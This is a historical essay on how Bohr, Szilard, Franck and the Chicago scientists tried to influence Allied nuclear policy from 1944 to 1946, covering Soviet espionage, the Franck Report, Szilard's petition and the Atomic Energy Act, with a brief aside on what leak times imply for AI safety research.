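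Bohr saw Churchill on 16 May 1944, three weeks before the Normandy landings. Sir Henry Dale, the president of the Royal Society, had helped to arrange the meeting but dreaded it, because he worried about Bohr's "mild, philosophical vagueness of expression, and his inarticulate whisper". Churchill spent much of the time bickering with his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, and Bohr hardly got to speak.

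Six days later Bohr tried again by letter. In *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (Bohr, 1944), he compares the physicists with alchemists and their work with the processes inside stars. He refers to control in one cautious paragraph and never mentions the Soviet Union. Near the end he passes on Frankfurter's message that the President saw "grave dangers, but also unique opportunities" in the project. Churchill could have read the whole letter without realising that Bohr wanted him to do anything. Oppenheimer knew of no reply from Churchill.

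Roosevelt was much more agreeable when he saw Bohr on 26 August 1944, having received the July memorandum through Frankfurter. He praised Bohr's ideas and promised to raise them with Churchill, which greatly encouraged Bohr. Bohr's letter of 7 September was mainly to thank Roosevelt, but it also suggested that prewar friendships between scientists might help to convey to other countries, "with entire regard to security", how much was at stake. Oppenheimer thought the letter might have done harm. Anyone who knew about Kapitza's letter could have read Bohr's as an offer to contact Moscow himself.

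### The Hyde Park agreement and Bush's record of it

Less than two weeks after that letter, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected what they took to be Bohr's proposal. The first of the three clauses in the *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944) turns down "the suggestion that the world should be informed" about the project with a view to international control. Bohr had in fact proposed a private approach to one ally, with a public announcement only if that succeeded. The same clause says that the two countries might perhaps use the bomb against Japan "after mature consideration". The second provides for continued collaboration after the war. The third calls for enquiries into "the activities of Professor Bohr" and for steps to ensure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

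Churchill wrote to Cherwell that Bohr ought to be locked up, or at any rate made to see that he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Aaserud attributes Churchill's suspicion mainly to Kapitza's letter to Bohr and partly to Bohr's conversation with Frankfurter.

After Roosevelt's death, Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy of the agreement. The State Department later printed the text in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)* but omitted the clause about Bohr.

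On 22 September 1944 Roosevelt called Vannevar Bush to the White House without telling him why. Cherwell and Admiral William Leahy, the President's chief of staff, were also there. According to *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944), Roosevelt was very worried about security and wanted to know whether Bohr was trustworthy and how Frankfurter had heard about the project. Bush blamed an unhappy group of physicists, one of whom had tried to see the President and had seen Mrs Roosevelt instead. Bush and Cherwell spoke up for Bohr.

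Bush then wrote that he believed Bohr wanted immediate disclosure, a threat against Germany, and a peace that Britain and America would keep by controlling the bomb between them. The last is nearly the opposite of what Bohr had written. Bush noted that these were only impressions, and he may only have been repeating what Roosevelt or Cherwell told him. Even so, a month after Bohr's long talk with the President, Bush, the government's chief organiser of war research, did not know what Bohr was proposing.

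This is especially odd because Bush had reached much the same conclusions on his own. He could not tell Roosevelt so in front of Cherwell, because he disagreed with the British about the future. The following day he and Groves agreed that Bohr was unlikely to be indiscreet about the more secret parts of the work, as Bush reported in Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944). In another *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), dated 25 September, Bush described warning Stimson that an Anglo-American monopoly might drive Russia into a secret effort of its own and lead to a clash "say 20 years from now". He argued instead for scientific exchange and an international agreement. Stimson seemed largely to agree, but doubted that anyone could hold Roosevelt's attention long enough to consider the matter thoroughly.

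By the autumn of 1944 Bohr, Bush and Conant all favoured some form of international control, and Stimson was sympathetic, but they never presented the case together. Bush and Cherwell helped to clear Bohr's name, but he had no further contact with Roosevelt, and he wanted to see Stimson but never did. Oppenheimer did not know whether Roosevelt read the March 1945 memorandum. After Roosevelt's death Bush passed Bohr's papers to Stimson. On 25 April Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum discussed with the President*, told Truman that the United States would almost certainly not keep its lead indefinitely, which was also the starting point of Bohr's argument. But Bush had been telling Stimson similar things for months.

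### What Stalin already knew

The clause about leaks was directed at Bohr, but another physicist, Klaus Fuchs, was working for Soviet intelligence. Fuchs, a German refugee in the British team, arrived at Los Alamos in August 1944, the month Bohr met Roosevelt.

By then Moscow had known about the project for more than two years. Soviet spies reported in early 1942 that the United States, Britain and Germany were all working on a bomb. In March 1943 one of them, probably Fuchs, passed on two very valuable facts, that a reactor could run on natural uranium and that the plutonium it made would work in a bomb. Soviet physicists had decided in 1940 that a reactor would need enriched uranium, because they had considered only an even mixture of uranium and moderator. Once they knew that natural uranium worked, they reconsidered the problem and almost immediately found the right arrangement, a lattice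 of separate uranium lumps.

More intelligence followed in early 1945, when a spy, probably the British diplomat Donald Maclean, told Moscow that the Americans and British were buying up the world's uranium. That October Fuchs handed over a very detailed description of the implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it goes off. A postwar Soviet estimate put the material from spies at 10,000 typewritten pages in total. Historians may not have found all the spies yet. The Moscow Times' *Historians unmask fourth Soviet spy in US Manhattan nuclear project* (2019) reports that the researchers Klehr and Haynes had identified a previously unknown spy named Seborer.

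Estimates of the time that espionage saved the Soviet bomb project usually run from one to two years. The historian Richard Rhodes, whom Ord cites, prefers two, mainly because the Soviets learned about plutonium in 1943 and would otherwise have had to wait until August 1945. Khariton and Smirnov, in *Soviet scientists speak out*, reject the idea that espionage rather than science produced the Soviet bomb. Yuli Khariton, one of the bomb's designers, pointed out that even the rich intelligence of 1945 needed an enormous amount of further work before anyone could use it.

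The Manhattan Project had wartime powers, a laboratory in the desert and strict compartmentalisation, yet its key ideas reached Moscow between about two months and two years after the breakthroughs. Ord thinks a private company in peacetime would probably keep its secrets less well. He applies this to a proposal in AI development to build a powerful system first and work out how to control it just before it becomes dangerous. If rivals are only months behind, the leader will have almost no time to spend on safety, so he concludes that safety research has to go on alongside development.

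Ord considers the objection that the Soviet case was unusual because Moscow had built spy networks before the war and could recruit idealists who rarely wanted money. He partly accepts this, but still expects spying to work well for those who choose to use it.

A bigger difficulty is that a country can know how to build a weapon long before it has one. The Soviet Union knew how to build a plutonium bomb by late 1945 but did not test one until August 1949, because it still had to find uranium, build reactors and extract the plutonium. Ord's leak times therefore understate the American lead, which was four years. How far the lesson applies to another technology depends on how much work remains after the ideas have leaked.

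### Terletsky's questions

After the war, Soviet intelligence approached Bohr directly. He had gone home to Copenhagen in the late summer of 1945 and was telling people that the Soviet government already knew all the essential secrets, and that America's only real advantage was in production. In *Beria's Cover Memo to Stalin on Niels Bohr* (1945), Lavrenty Beria, the secret-police chief who ran the Soviet bomb project, described Bohr as "progressive-minded" and a firm supporter of international scientific exchange, and wrote that this "gave us grounds" to send a team to see him. As cover, the team claimed to be looking for equipment the Germans had looted from Soviet institutes.

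Yakov Terletsky, a Moscow physicist, questioned Bohr at Bohr's institute on 14 and 16 November 1945. Terletsky worked on statistical physics and had spent less than a week learning the basics of nuclear technology. According to *What Bohr told Beria* (Wellerstein, 2012), Beria preferred a novice because an expert's questions would have shown Bohr how much the Soviets knew. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, and his colleagues had prepared Terletsky's 22 questions. The Wilson Center's *The Interrogation of Niels Bohr* (1945) contains the full list and the answers.

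Wellerstein compared some of the answers with the Smyth Report, the US government's official account of the project, published that August.

| Question | Bohr's answer | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| How did the Americans obtain uranium-235? | By diffusion and by mass spectrograph, on an enormous scale | In the Smyth Report |
| How many neutrons does each fission release? | More than two; he could not give exact figures | Wellerstein is sure he knew them |
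| Does waste from fission slow a reactor down? | Yes, but as far as he knew the Americans did not stop specially to remove it | Muddled; Bohr may not have known the details |
| What material did the bombs contain? | He did not know; evidently plutonium or uranium-235 | Wellerstein thinks he was lying |
| Is there any defence against the bomb? | None except international control | Bohr's longest answer |
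| Are the reports of a "super-bomb" justified? | A heavier bomb would be pointless, and one made from a new substance was "unreal" | Wrong, whether or not Bohr knew it |
| Does the bomb work by compressing its material? | There is no need for this | Misleading; the implosion bomb did exactly that |

In the most telling exchange, Bohr told Terletsky that exact neutron values did not matter, although they are important for calculating how much material a bomb needs. Other answers were vague because he had little information to give. He said he had never seen an American plant and that some of what he knew came from informal chats with colleagues.

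Kurchatov's verdict was brief and surprisingly favourable. *Kurchatov's Evaluation of Niels Bohr's Questioning* (Kurchatov, 1945) divided the questions into those about the main lines of work and those about specific data. It said that Bohr had given definite answers to the first group, but reported none to the second. The answer on uranium-235 had "completely satisfied" the physicist who asked for it. Kurchatov also thought that Bohr's remark about how effectively a bomb uses its uranium deserved theoretical study. Wellerstein guesses that Kurchatov was favourable because he wanted to keep Beria happy with everyone involved. The answer on uranium-235 was useful only to someone who suspected that the Smyth Report was a trick, and the Soviets had some reason to suspect this.

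Bohr's replies still seem to have had some effect. According to Atomic Archive's *Bohr's Opinion and the Technical Council of the Special Committee*, his dismissal of the super-bomb strengthened the view that the atomic bomb should come first, though it did not calm Soviet worries. Kurchatov still had several scientists look into a hydrogen weapon, and they reported in December. Bohr also used the question about defence to make his case for international control. Beria attached the answers to his intelligence memo to Stalin, so nearly four months after Hiroshima, Stalin was sent the argument that Bohr had wanted an American president to put to him in 1944.

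In 1994 Pavel Sudoplatov, a former Soviet intelligence officer who had overseen the mission, claimed in a memoir that Bohr's advice had enabled the Soviets to start their first reactor. He also accused Oppenheimer, Fermi and Szilard of helping Soviet spies. The documents on the Copenhagen mission came to light within months, and two Russian historians who discussed them in the Wilson Center's *CWIHP Bulletin 4* (1994) concluded that Bohr had passed on nothing secret. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the memoir repeatedly confused Bohr's wish for political cooperation with a wish to share secrets. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the FBI had reviewed its classified files and dismissed the accusations against all four men.

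If Bohr gave away anything, it was trivial, though not everyone accepts this. A letter to The New York Review of Books argued that there had been a third meeting and that Bohr gave insight into problems that were troubling Soviet scientists. *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during World War II* goes further, crediting the interview with supplying "the missing information" for the bomb. Both rely on Kurchatov's evaluation, which is too weak to support these claims. Fuchs had delivered a detailed description of the implosion bomb a month earlier, and Bohr told Terletsky that compression was unnecessary.

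Bohr probably learned nothing useful either. Terletsky's questions were so basic that they would have suggested the Soviet programme was at an early stage, as Beria presumably intended.

### From private letters to an open one

Bohr kept trying to reach American officials privately. In 1948 he gave Secretary of State George Marshall a memorandum proposing that the United States offer "immediate measures towards openness on a mutual basis". He reprinted the passage in *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950). Each country would get whatever information it wanted about conditions in the others. Bohr admitted that this might seem utopian. He hoped Marshall would announce the proposal at the United Nations, but Marshall did not.

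On 9 June 1950 Bohr finally made his wartime efforts public in an open letter. The timing was unlucky because the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, Truman had decided to pursue a hydrogen bomb, and the Korean War began sixteen days later. The letter also coincided with the Stockholm Appeal, a popular petition to abolish nuclear weapons. Bohr was urged to sign the petition but refused, insisting that governments had to exchange information fully before anything else could work.

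### Could an early approach have changed Soviet policy?

The best argument for Bohr's plan is that Stalin already knew about the project, so Roosevelt would have revealed hardly anything by mentioning it. But Stalin had no sign of American goodwill. His spies were telling him that his allies had a secret weapon and were cornering the uranium, while the allies themselves told him nothing. If he was ever going to consider an alternative to building his own bomb, it was probably in 1944, when the Soviet programme was still small. It had restarted in 1943 with about 20 scientists, and Stalin did not put the full resources of the state behind it until after Hiroshima.

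But Roosevelt did not know how much had leaked. Ord thinks in hindsight that there was little to lose, but is unsure whether the plan was a good idea given the information available at the time. One of the most valuable secrets about the bomb was that it was feasible. A serious approach from an American president would have strongly hinted at this, and Stalin might have expanded his programme a year earlier as a result.

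Historians disagree about how much was at stake. Martin Sherwin, in *A World Destroyed* (1975), emphasises that Roosevelt knew there was an alternative and chose a monopoly that might be useful in diplomacy. Rhodes, too, writes about Bohr's vision with great sympathy. David Holloway is more doubtful in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the standard history of the Soviet project, and thinks that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb in any case. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008), argue that the obstacle was deeper, because only total cooperation would have protected anybody and no two countries were less prepared for it.

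The sceptics seem right on the main point, that Stalin was unlikely to agree. Bohr's plan required him to let foreigners inspect any factory or military site in a country he ruled largely through secrecy and fear. He would have had to do this while the Americans had the bomb, or nearly had it, and he did not. Bohr's supporters have never produced evidence that Stalin would have considered it. Even Oppenheimer, who revered Bohr, could find nothing in Stalin's behaviour to give "any shred of hope".

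The Terletsky mission is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows how Soviet intelligence treated a friendly scientist in November 1945, after the Americans had kept the bomb from their ally and then used it. In the spring of 1944, Moscow had sent Bohr a letter from an old friend. It may have been a recruitment attempt, but it might also have been a way to open talks.

Scientists probably could not have prepared the way for talks as Bohr hoped, though. His natural contact in Moscow was Kapitza, who had little power. On 25 November 1945, nine days after Terletsky's second visit, Kapitza wrote to Stalin to complain about how Beria was running the atomic project. He compared Beria to a conductor who waves the baton without understanding the score, but Beria stayed in charge.

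A more modest claim for Bohr's plan is that it would have been good for the Americans. Roosevelt would at least have learned Stalin's answer. Oppenheimer thought that following Bohr's advice might have cured his country of its "delusions about the effectiveness of secrecy" and its sense of omnipotence. He called that sense of omnipotence "rather blasphemous" in the essay and "sleazy" in the version he gave at Los Alamos, which appears in Meade's *J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2023).

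## The Chicago scientists: from secret protest to a law on civilian control, 1945-46

The scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago had much the same worries as Bohr, but he took his case to a president and a prime minister, while they mostly had to take theirs to the Army. They had more time to worry than their colleagues at Los Alamos, because by 1944 they had solved most of the problems in their part of the work. The younger scientists organised seminars on the future of atomic energy although the Army had ordered them to meet only in twos and threes, as Byers recounts in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (2002). One of them, the physicist John Simpson, did not know that the senior scientists James Franck and Leo Szilard were discussing the same questions.

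In the summer of 1945 the Chicago group tried and failed to stop the United States from dropping atomic bombs on Japanese cities without warning. Within months, many of the same people had helped to defeat a War Department bill in Congress, though they were no more eminent and had no more official power than before.

### Szilard and Byrnes

In March 1945 Szilard wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt, arguing that the bomb would matter far more after the war than during it and that its existence might leave the United States worse off. An enemy could attack without aircraft by smuggling a fairly small number of bombs in along the long American coastline in peacetime, trucking them into cities and setting them off later. Einstein again lent his name, signing a letter that asked Roosevelt to see Szilard. Szilard also showed the memorandum to Arthur Compton, the laboratory's director, and was relieved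 that Compton hoped it would reach the President. Less than five minutes after Szilard returned to his office, a colleague knocked and told him that Roosevelt was dead. Einstein's letter was still unopened on the President's desk.

Szilard knew many people who knew Roosevelt but nobody close to Truman. He got an appointment at the White House through an acquaintance with connections in Kansas City, Truman's political base. Truman's staff sent him on to James Byrnes, the future secretary of state. In late May, Szilard visited Byrnes at home in South Carolina with the chemist Harold Urey and Walter Bartky of the Chicago laboratory. Szilard argued against using the bomb on Japan, warned of an arms race, and proposed that a group of scientists advise the Cabinet directly.

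Byrnes disliked Szilard. Palladium's *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021), an essay by the entrepreneur Zachary Lerangis, quotes Byrnes's recollection that Szilard's manner and "his desire to participate in policymaking" had made a bad impression. Szilard remembered Byrnes talking about Soviet control of Poland, Romania and Hungary, and about how the bomb might help. He joked afterwards that he should have been the American secretary of state and Byrnes the Hungarian physicist. The bad impression mattered because Byrnes also represented Truman on the Interim Committee, which was about to advise on the bomb's use. Szilard then tried to persuade Oppenheimer, who was in Washington for the committee's meeting, but Oppenheimer disagreed with him.

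### The Interim Committee's advice

The committee met on 31 May and 1 June. Burr's guide to the declassified records, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (2005), lists the first day's topics, which included whether to inform the Soviet Union and what to do about "undesirable scientists". The members agreed that the best target would be an important war plant that employed many workers and was closely surrounded by their houses. On the second day, according to *The Manhattan Project*, they heard from executives of four industrial contractors, DuPont, Tennessee Eastman, Westinghouse and Union Carbide, but the Chicago scientists never got such a hearing.

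That same day the committee accepted Byrnes's recommendation that the United States use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible. It also advised against any warning. Byers reports that historians believe Byrnes went to see Truman later that day and that Truman made his decision then. Others doubt that Truman had much of a decision to make. Burr cites Barton Bernstein's view that Truman never questioned the assumption that he would use the bomb, and Robert Norris's description of a "decision not to override previous plans".

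The committee had given its advice before the Chicago scientists began writing theirs, though they may not have known this. Compton returned and briefed his staff on 2 June. According to the official history, he told them what the committee had found, but Byers thinks he told the senior scientists only that it existed, not that it would recommend immediate use. The scientists behaved as though there were still time. On 6 June a group of them asked the committee to add a chemist to its Scientific Panel and suggested Urey, who had just visited Byrnes with Szilard.

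### The Franck Report

Compton let Franck, a Nobel laureate and refugee from Germany, lead a study of the bomb's social and political implications. As a young man, Franck had been an officer in the German unit that introduced chlorine gas to the battlefield. His friend Bohr had criticised him harshly for it, and he came to regret it deeply, according to *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*, an essay in The Atlantic by the political scientist John Mark Hansen. In an April 1945 memorandum that the science writer Garisto quotes, Franck warned that the secrecy rules would become "intolerable" if they brought scientists' consciences into conflict with their oaths.

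Franck's committee had seven members, including Szilard, the chemist Glenn Seaborg and the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch, who wrote most of the report. They finished it on 11 June. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) began by disclaiming any authority on national or international policy. The members explained that they were writing because they belonged to a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger of which the rest of mankind was unaware.

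They first ruled out the ways the United States might protect itself without an agreement. Secrecy would work for a few years at most, since Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and could retrace the American steps. Buying up the uranium ore would not work either, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and no country could base its security on the hope that this land contained no large deposits. Outproducing every rival would give the United States more and better bombs, but a rival who expected to lose a long contest would be more tempted to strike first, and no other weapon favoured the attacker so heavily.

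If all three failed and there was no agreement, the only protection left was to move people and factories out of the cities. The committee estimated that within ten years, a bomb with 20 kilograms of explosive material might have the force of 20,000 tons of TNT and destroy three square miles. A country that could spare ten tons of such material for a surprise attack could therefore expect to devastate at least 500 square miles. Americans would have to spread out until no 500 square miles held enough industry or people to be worth attacking. The committee admitted that the difficulties of this were "staggering", but included the calculation to show the alternative to an agreement.

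Everything then depended on trust, and the committee thought the way the world first learned of the bomb could create or destroy that trust. Other countries would find it hard to believe that a nation which had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it on a city wanted to abolish it. The committee therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of all the United Nations. The United States could then say that it had the weapon, had not used it, and would give it up if others joined in supervising it. If Japan ignored an ultimatum after the demonstration, the United States might still use the bomb against it, with the approval of the United Nations and of the American public.

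The committee also thought that if international control was hopeless, the United States should postpone even a demonstration of the bomb. It expected an arms race to start in earnest "not later than the morning after" the bomb's first appearance, so each month of secrecy would add to the American lead. Rivals who were only guessing that a bomb would work would enter the race reluctantly. In five or six years, new processes using the more common forms of uranium and thorium might provide a substantial stockpile. The committee added that waiting could backfire if Congress refused to pay for a weapon it had never seen, or if enough information leaked to start the race anyway.

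The committee's forecasts were fairly accurate. It expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet test came four years later. Its estimate that a rival could catch up in eight to ten years was too short, since the Soviet stockpile did not match the American one in size until the late 1970s. The committee correctly predicted how Moscow would react to Hiroshima. According to *Not just Oppenheimer* (von Hippel, 2024), Stalin reportedly told the heads of his bomb project that "the balance has been destroyed", and he gave their work top priority.

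The case for delay was weaker than the committee could have known, because Soviet spies had already told Stalin that the Americans were building a bomb. The committee also said very little about Japan. It doubted that the first bombs would break Japanese resistance when so many cities had already burned, but it did not explain why an explosion on an empty island would do better. Even officials who agreed with its prediction could draw the opposite conclusion. Martin Sherwin, cited by Burr, observed that Franck's committee and Truman's advisers both expected an atomic attack to shock the Soviets. The committee thought this would ruin the chance of an agreement, while Byrnes thought it would be useful.

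### The Scientific Panel's reply

Compton sent the report to Stimson on 12 June with a covering memorandum that criticised it. He complained that the report did not mention the lives the bomb might save, or the danger that without its use in this war the world would have no adequate warning about the next one. Byers thinks he meant to weaken the report's effect. Compton was wrong on the first point, because the report said that the loss of international confidence might outweigh "the saving of American lives". He also assured Stimson that the Scientific Panel, on which he sat with Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, would consider the matter and reply within days.

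The panel replied on 16 June with a two-page note, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), which Oppenheimer signed for all four members. They reported that their fellow scientists disagreed about using the weapons. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration, because they hoped to outlaw the weapon and feared that using it would weaken the American position in later talks. Others wanted to save American lives, and cared more about preventing war than about eliminating this particular weapon. The panel sided more with the second group. Its members could propose no demonstration "likely to bring an end to the war" and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They ended by saying that scientists had no claim to special competence in political, social or military problems.

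Von Hippel objects that the committee asked the panel only whether a demonstration could end the war as effectively as bombing a city, which left out the lesson Moscow would draw from a surprise attack. His criticism of the question is fair, but he gives the panel slightly too little credit for considering other countries in its answer. The panel wrote that the first use should improve international relations, and advised telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon beforehand and asking for their suggestions. Its position on consulting Moscow was close to that of the Chicago dissenters. However, its members did not explain why they thought a warning followed by the bombing of a city would leave the Soviets willing to cooperate.

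The Interim Committee reaffirmed its advice on 21 June. Five days later Stimson's assistant, George Harrison, sent him a summary of the Chicago arguments. National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) says it is unclear whether Stimson ever read the scientists' report itself. The scientists heard nothing back, and Rabinowitch later described the feeling of being behind a "soundproof wall". Manhattan Project censors went through every copy of the report with ink. They blotted out one sentence, and where the report called the bomb a million times more destructive than a rocket bomb, they changed "million" to "thousand".

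Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy and a member of the committee, then changed his mind. On 27 June he wrote that the United States should give Japan a preliminary warning, to keep its standing as a "great humanitarian nation". He had no more effect than Szilard, who had neither Bard's rank nor a place on the committee.

### The poll and the petition

Szilard started a petition to Truman at the beginning of July. In his cover letter, he admitted that the chance of influencing events might be small, but he thought it important for a large number of the bomb's makers to go on record. He pointed out that many of them blamed individual Germans for not protesting against what Germany had done, and that Americans could protest without risking their lives. Around this time, telephone calls from Chicago to Los Alamos suddenly became impossible, and he inferred that a test was close.

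The first version of Szilard's petition asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. According to a note on the text in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, it collected 59 signatures in Chicago, but Szilard never submitted it and rewrote it to attract more signers. The final version of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, he should decide the question himself, with the moral responsibilities in mind. The petition conceded that atomic attacks might be an effective way to fight.

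Seventy people, including Szilard, signed the petition. They ranged from Eugene Wigner, who had helped bring about the 1939 letter to Roosevelt, to junior chemists, research assistants and a technician. Szilard gained only eleven signatures by softening the text. Of the seven members of Franck's committee, only Szilard and J. J. Nickson signed, so even people who had argued in June against a surprise attack did not necessarily want to petition the President about it.

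Compton had meanwhile asked for a poll of the Chicago staff. Daniels described the procedure to him in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (1945). Eight section chiefs received the questions by hand and showed them to members of their groups, who each put the number of their choice in an envelope. About two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections polled took part.

| Option | Votes | Share |
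|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
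| Keep it as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The poll is a better guide to opinion than the petition, because Daniels asked supporters of bombing as well as opponents. Only 15 percent chose unrestricted military use, and 72 percent wanted Japan to have another chance to surrender before the United States used the weapon in full. But the most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", was badly worded. It could mean bombing an isolated naval base or a city, and those who voted for it could have wondered after Hiroshima whether this was what they had chosen. If it meant an attack, 61 percent accepted military use from the start. Compton, who passed the result on to the Army, wrote that the favoured option agreed with his own preference.

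The petition did badly outside Chicago. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes how it spread quickly at Oak Ridge until the Army stopped it, on the ground that a petition against using a bomb revealed that the bomb existed. Compartmentalisation also kept the numbers down, since many workers did not know what they were making. At Los Alamos, Edward Teller was supposed to collect signatures, but Oppenheimer, who had given the government his own advice on the bomb's use a month earlier, persuaded him that scientists should not apply that kind of political pressure. Teller later said he was ashamed of letting Oppenheimer talk him out of it.

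General Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves kept it until August, after the order to bomb had gone out on 25 July. When the petition reached Stimson's office, an assistant marked it secret and filed it, and Truman never saw it.

Truman would probably have felt free to ignore the petition if he had seen it. On 26 July, for reasons unrelated to Szilard, the United States, Britain and China published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration. The terms promised Japanese soldiers a return to peaceful lives, and Japan did not accept them. Truman could have claimed that this met the petition's first demand, though the declaration did not mention the bomb or the emperor's future. Several senior officials thought the emperor was the key to surrender. Joseph Grew, the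 acting secretary of state and a former ambassador to Japan, told Truman in June that silence about the emperor would prolong the war. Stimson wanted to promise that the emperor could stay, and an early draft of the declaration did so, but Byrnes opposed the promise and it was removed.

Groves also wrote to Churchill's adviser Lord Cherwell to find out whether Szilard had ever told the British anything classified, which might have exposed him to prosecution, but nothing came of it. The less famous signers had less protection. The Army's file on the petition contains two lists, probably from late 1945 and late 1946, that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often give the date their employment ended. The editor who published the lists concludes that the Army used them to retaliate, which is plausible, but the lists alone do not prove it. The museum says that few of the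 signers were able to continue weapons work after the war.

### The fight over the May-Johnson bill

On 10 September 1945 the Chicago Tribune (1945) reported that University of Chicago staff were urging the government to share the secret of the bomb. At least five of the names in the article also appear on Szilard's petition, which the Army had been able to stop its signers from circulating two months earlier. Nichols still tried to keep the scientists quiet, writing to Szilard that Japan's surrender had not changed the secrecy rules and that "loose talk" was putting the nation's future at risk. But the government had itself announced the bomb and published the Smyth Report, and it could hardly forbid physicists to discuss what was in the newspapers.

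Congress now had to decide who would run atomic energy in peacetime. The Interim Committee's duties had included preparing legislation, and the War Department had a bill ready. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it on 3 October. It would have given control over every form of atomic energy to a commission on which military officers could serve alongside civilians. Anyone who broke its secrecy rules could face ten years in prison and a fine of $10,000. Many physicists thought the bill threatened their whole field, because a professor with no interest in weapons might need the commission's permission to do research or publish it.

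May meant to move quickly and held a single day of hearings, at which the witnesses supported the bill. The scientists responded faster than he expected. Groves had brought them together at a few large sites, so they already had a network, and some had been active in left-wing scientific associations in the 1930s. Scientists in Chicago sent telegrams to Los Alamos, and those at Oak Ridge telephoned colleagues in New York. Their pressure got the hearings reopened, and Szilard testified against the bill.

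But their best-known colleagues, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence, signed a letter urging Congress to pass the bill without delay. Loyalty to Oppenheimer was strong at Los Alamos, and on 16 October Willy Higinbotham, a physicist there, told the Chicago group that the laboratory was discussing the bill "for all we are worth" but had not reached agreement. It reached agreement by the end of the month. The four main sites agreed to send people to Washington to meet senators three times a week.

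Their organisation was very small. Von Hippel writes that within a month the site groups had a Washington office staffed by volunteers and had created the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists. Politicians and reporters were keen to meet the scientists, because hardly anybody in Congress had heard of uranium-235 before August, and these articulate young people had helped to make it and would explain it over dinner. They argued that civilians should control atomic energy, that secrecy would damage science, and that the bomb needed international control. Garisto records the slogan, "NO SECRET; NO DEFENSE; WORLD CONTROL!", and fairly calls it "somewhat ambiguous".

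Truman had dropped his support for the bill by the end of November. The scientists deserve much of the credit, but officials in Truman's Budget Bureau also disliked the bill because they thought it put the commission too far beyond the President's control. Some senators, including Brien McMahon of Connecticut, resented May's attempt to hurry it through a House committee. McMahon, an ambitious newcomer, became chairman of a special Senate committee on atomic energy. When Szilard testified before that committee, he gave so many facts that McMahon advised an Army captain who was taking notes to wait for the transcript and take that to Groves.

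McMahon introduced his own bill on 20 December. It kept military officers off the commission and supported "the dissemination of scientific and technical information". Truman signed a much altered version, the Atomic Energy Act, on 1 August 1946.

### What the Act contained

The scientists won civilian control, the point they had campaigned on hardest. A commission of five civilians, appointed by the President with the Senate's consent, took over the Manhattan Project's plants and laboratories on 1 January 1947 and owned the country's fissile material. The Act also created a civilian General Advisory Committee, which gave scientists a permanent role advising the commission on scientific and technical matters, but no vote on it. Groves suspected that Szilard had written the law.

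The law's secrecy section was not what Szilard wanted. In February 1946 news broke that Canada had uncovered a Soviet spy ring that had obtained information about atomic research. Senators who had listened to arguments for openness now wanted to protect atomic information. They rewrote the section on spreading information as one on controlling it, and created a category called "restricted data". This covered all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power. Such information was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even a scientist with no government connection, until the commission decided to release it. The maximum penalty for passing it on with intent to injure the United States was death, which was harsher than the ten years in prison that had earlier alarmed the scientists.

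The armed forces also recovered some of what they had lost. Senator Arthur Vandenberg secured an amendment that created a Military Liaison Committee, which the commission had to consult on military uses of atomic energy. If the committee's officers objected to a decision, they could appeal to the service secretaries, who could take the matter to the President. An officer also headed the commission's division for weapons. The War Department had asked for much more in October, but these provisions ensured that civilians would not decide about weapons alone.

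The Act hurt Britain most, though nobody had campaigned for that. It ended the exchange of atomic information with other countries and made no exception for Britain, which had shared the MAUD report and sent a team to Los Alamos. The members of Congress who drafted it broke an American commitment because they did not know about the Quebec Agreement or Roosevelt's promise at Hyde Park. The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb, and tested it in 1952. Full cooperation on weapons did not resume until 1958.

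Some of this would probably have happened anyway. As early as June 1945 the Interim Committee had recommended cancelling the clause in the Quebec Agreement that gave Britain a veto over using the bomb, and the spy scare would have led Congress to tighten any bill then before it. But the scientists had moved the decision from the War Department to Congress, and they could not control what Congress did. The law they helped to pass treated nearly the whole subject as secret, although their own slogan had been that there was no secret to protect.

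### Must one be the decision-maker?

Lerangis's essay grew out of research with Samo Burja, a writer on institutions. In a joint report on Szilard's and Bohr's attempts to influence nuclear policy, they concluded that prestige, expertise, good arguments and access to powerful people are not enough to influence decisions reliably, and that to do so "you must yourself be the decision-maker".

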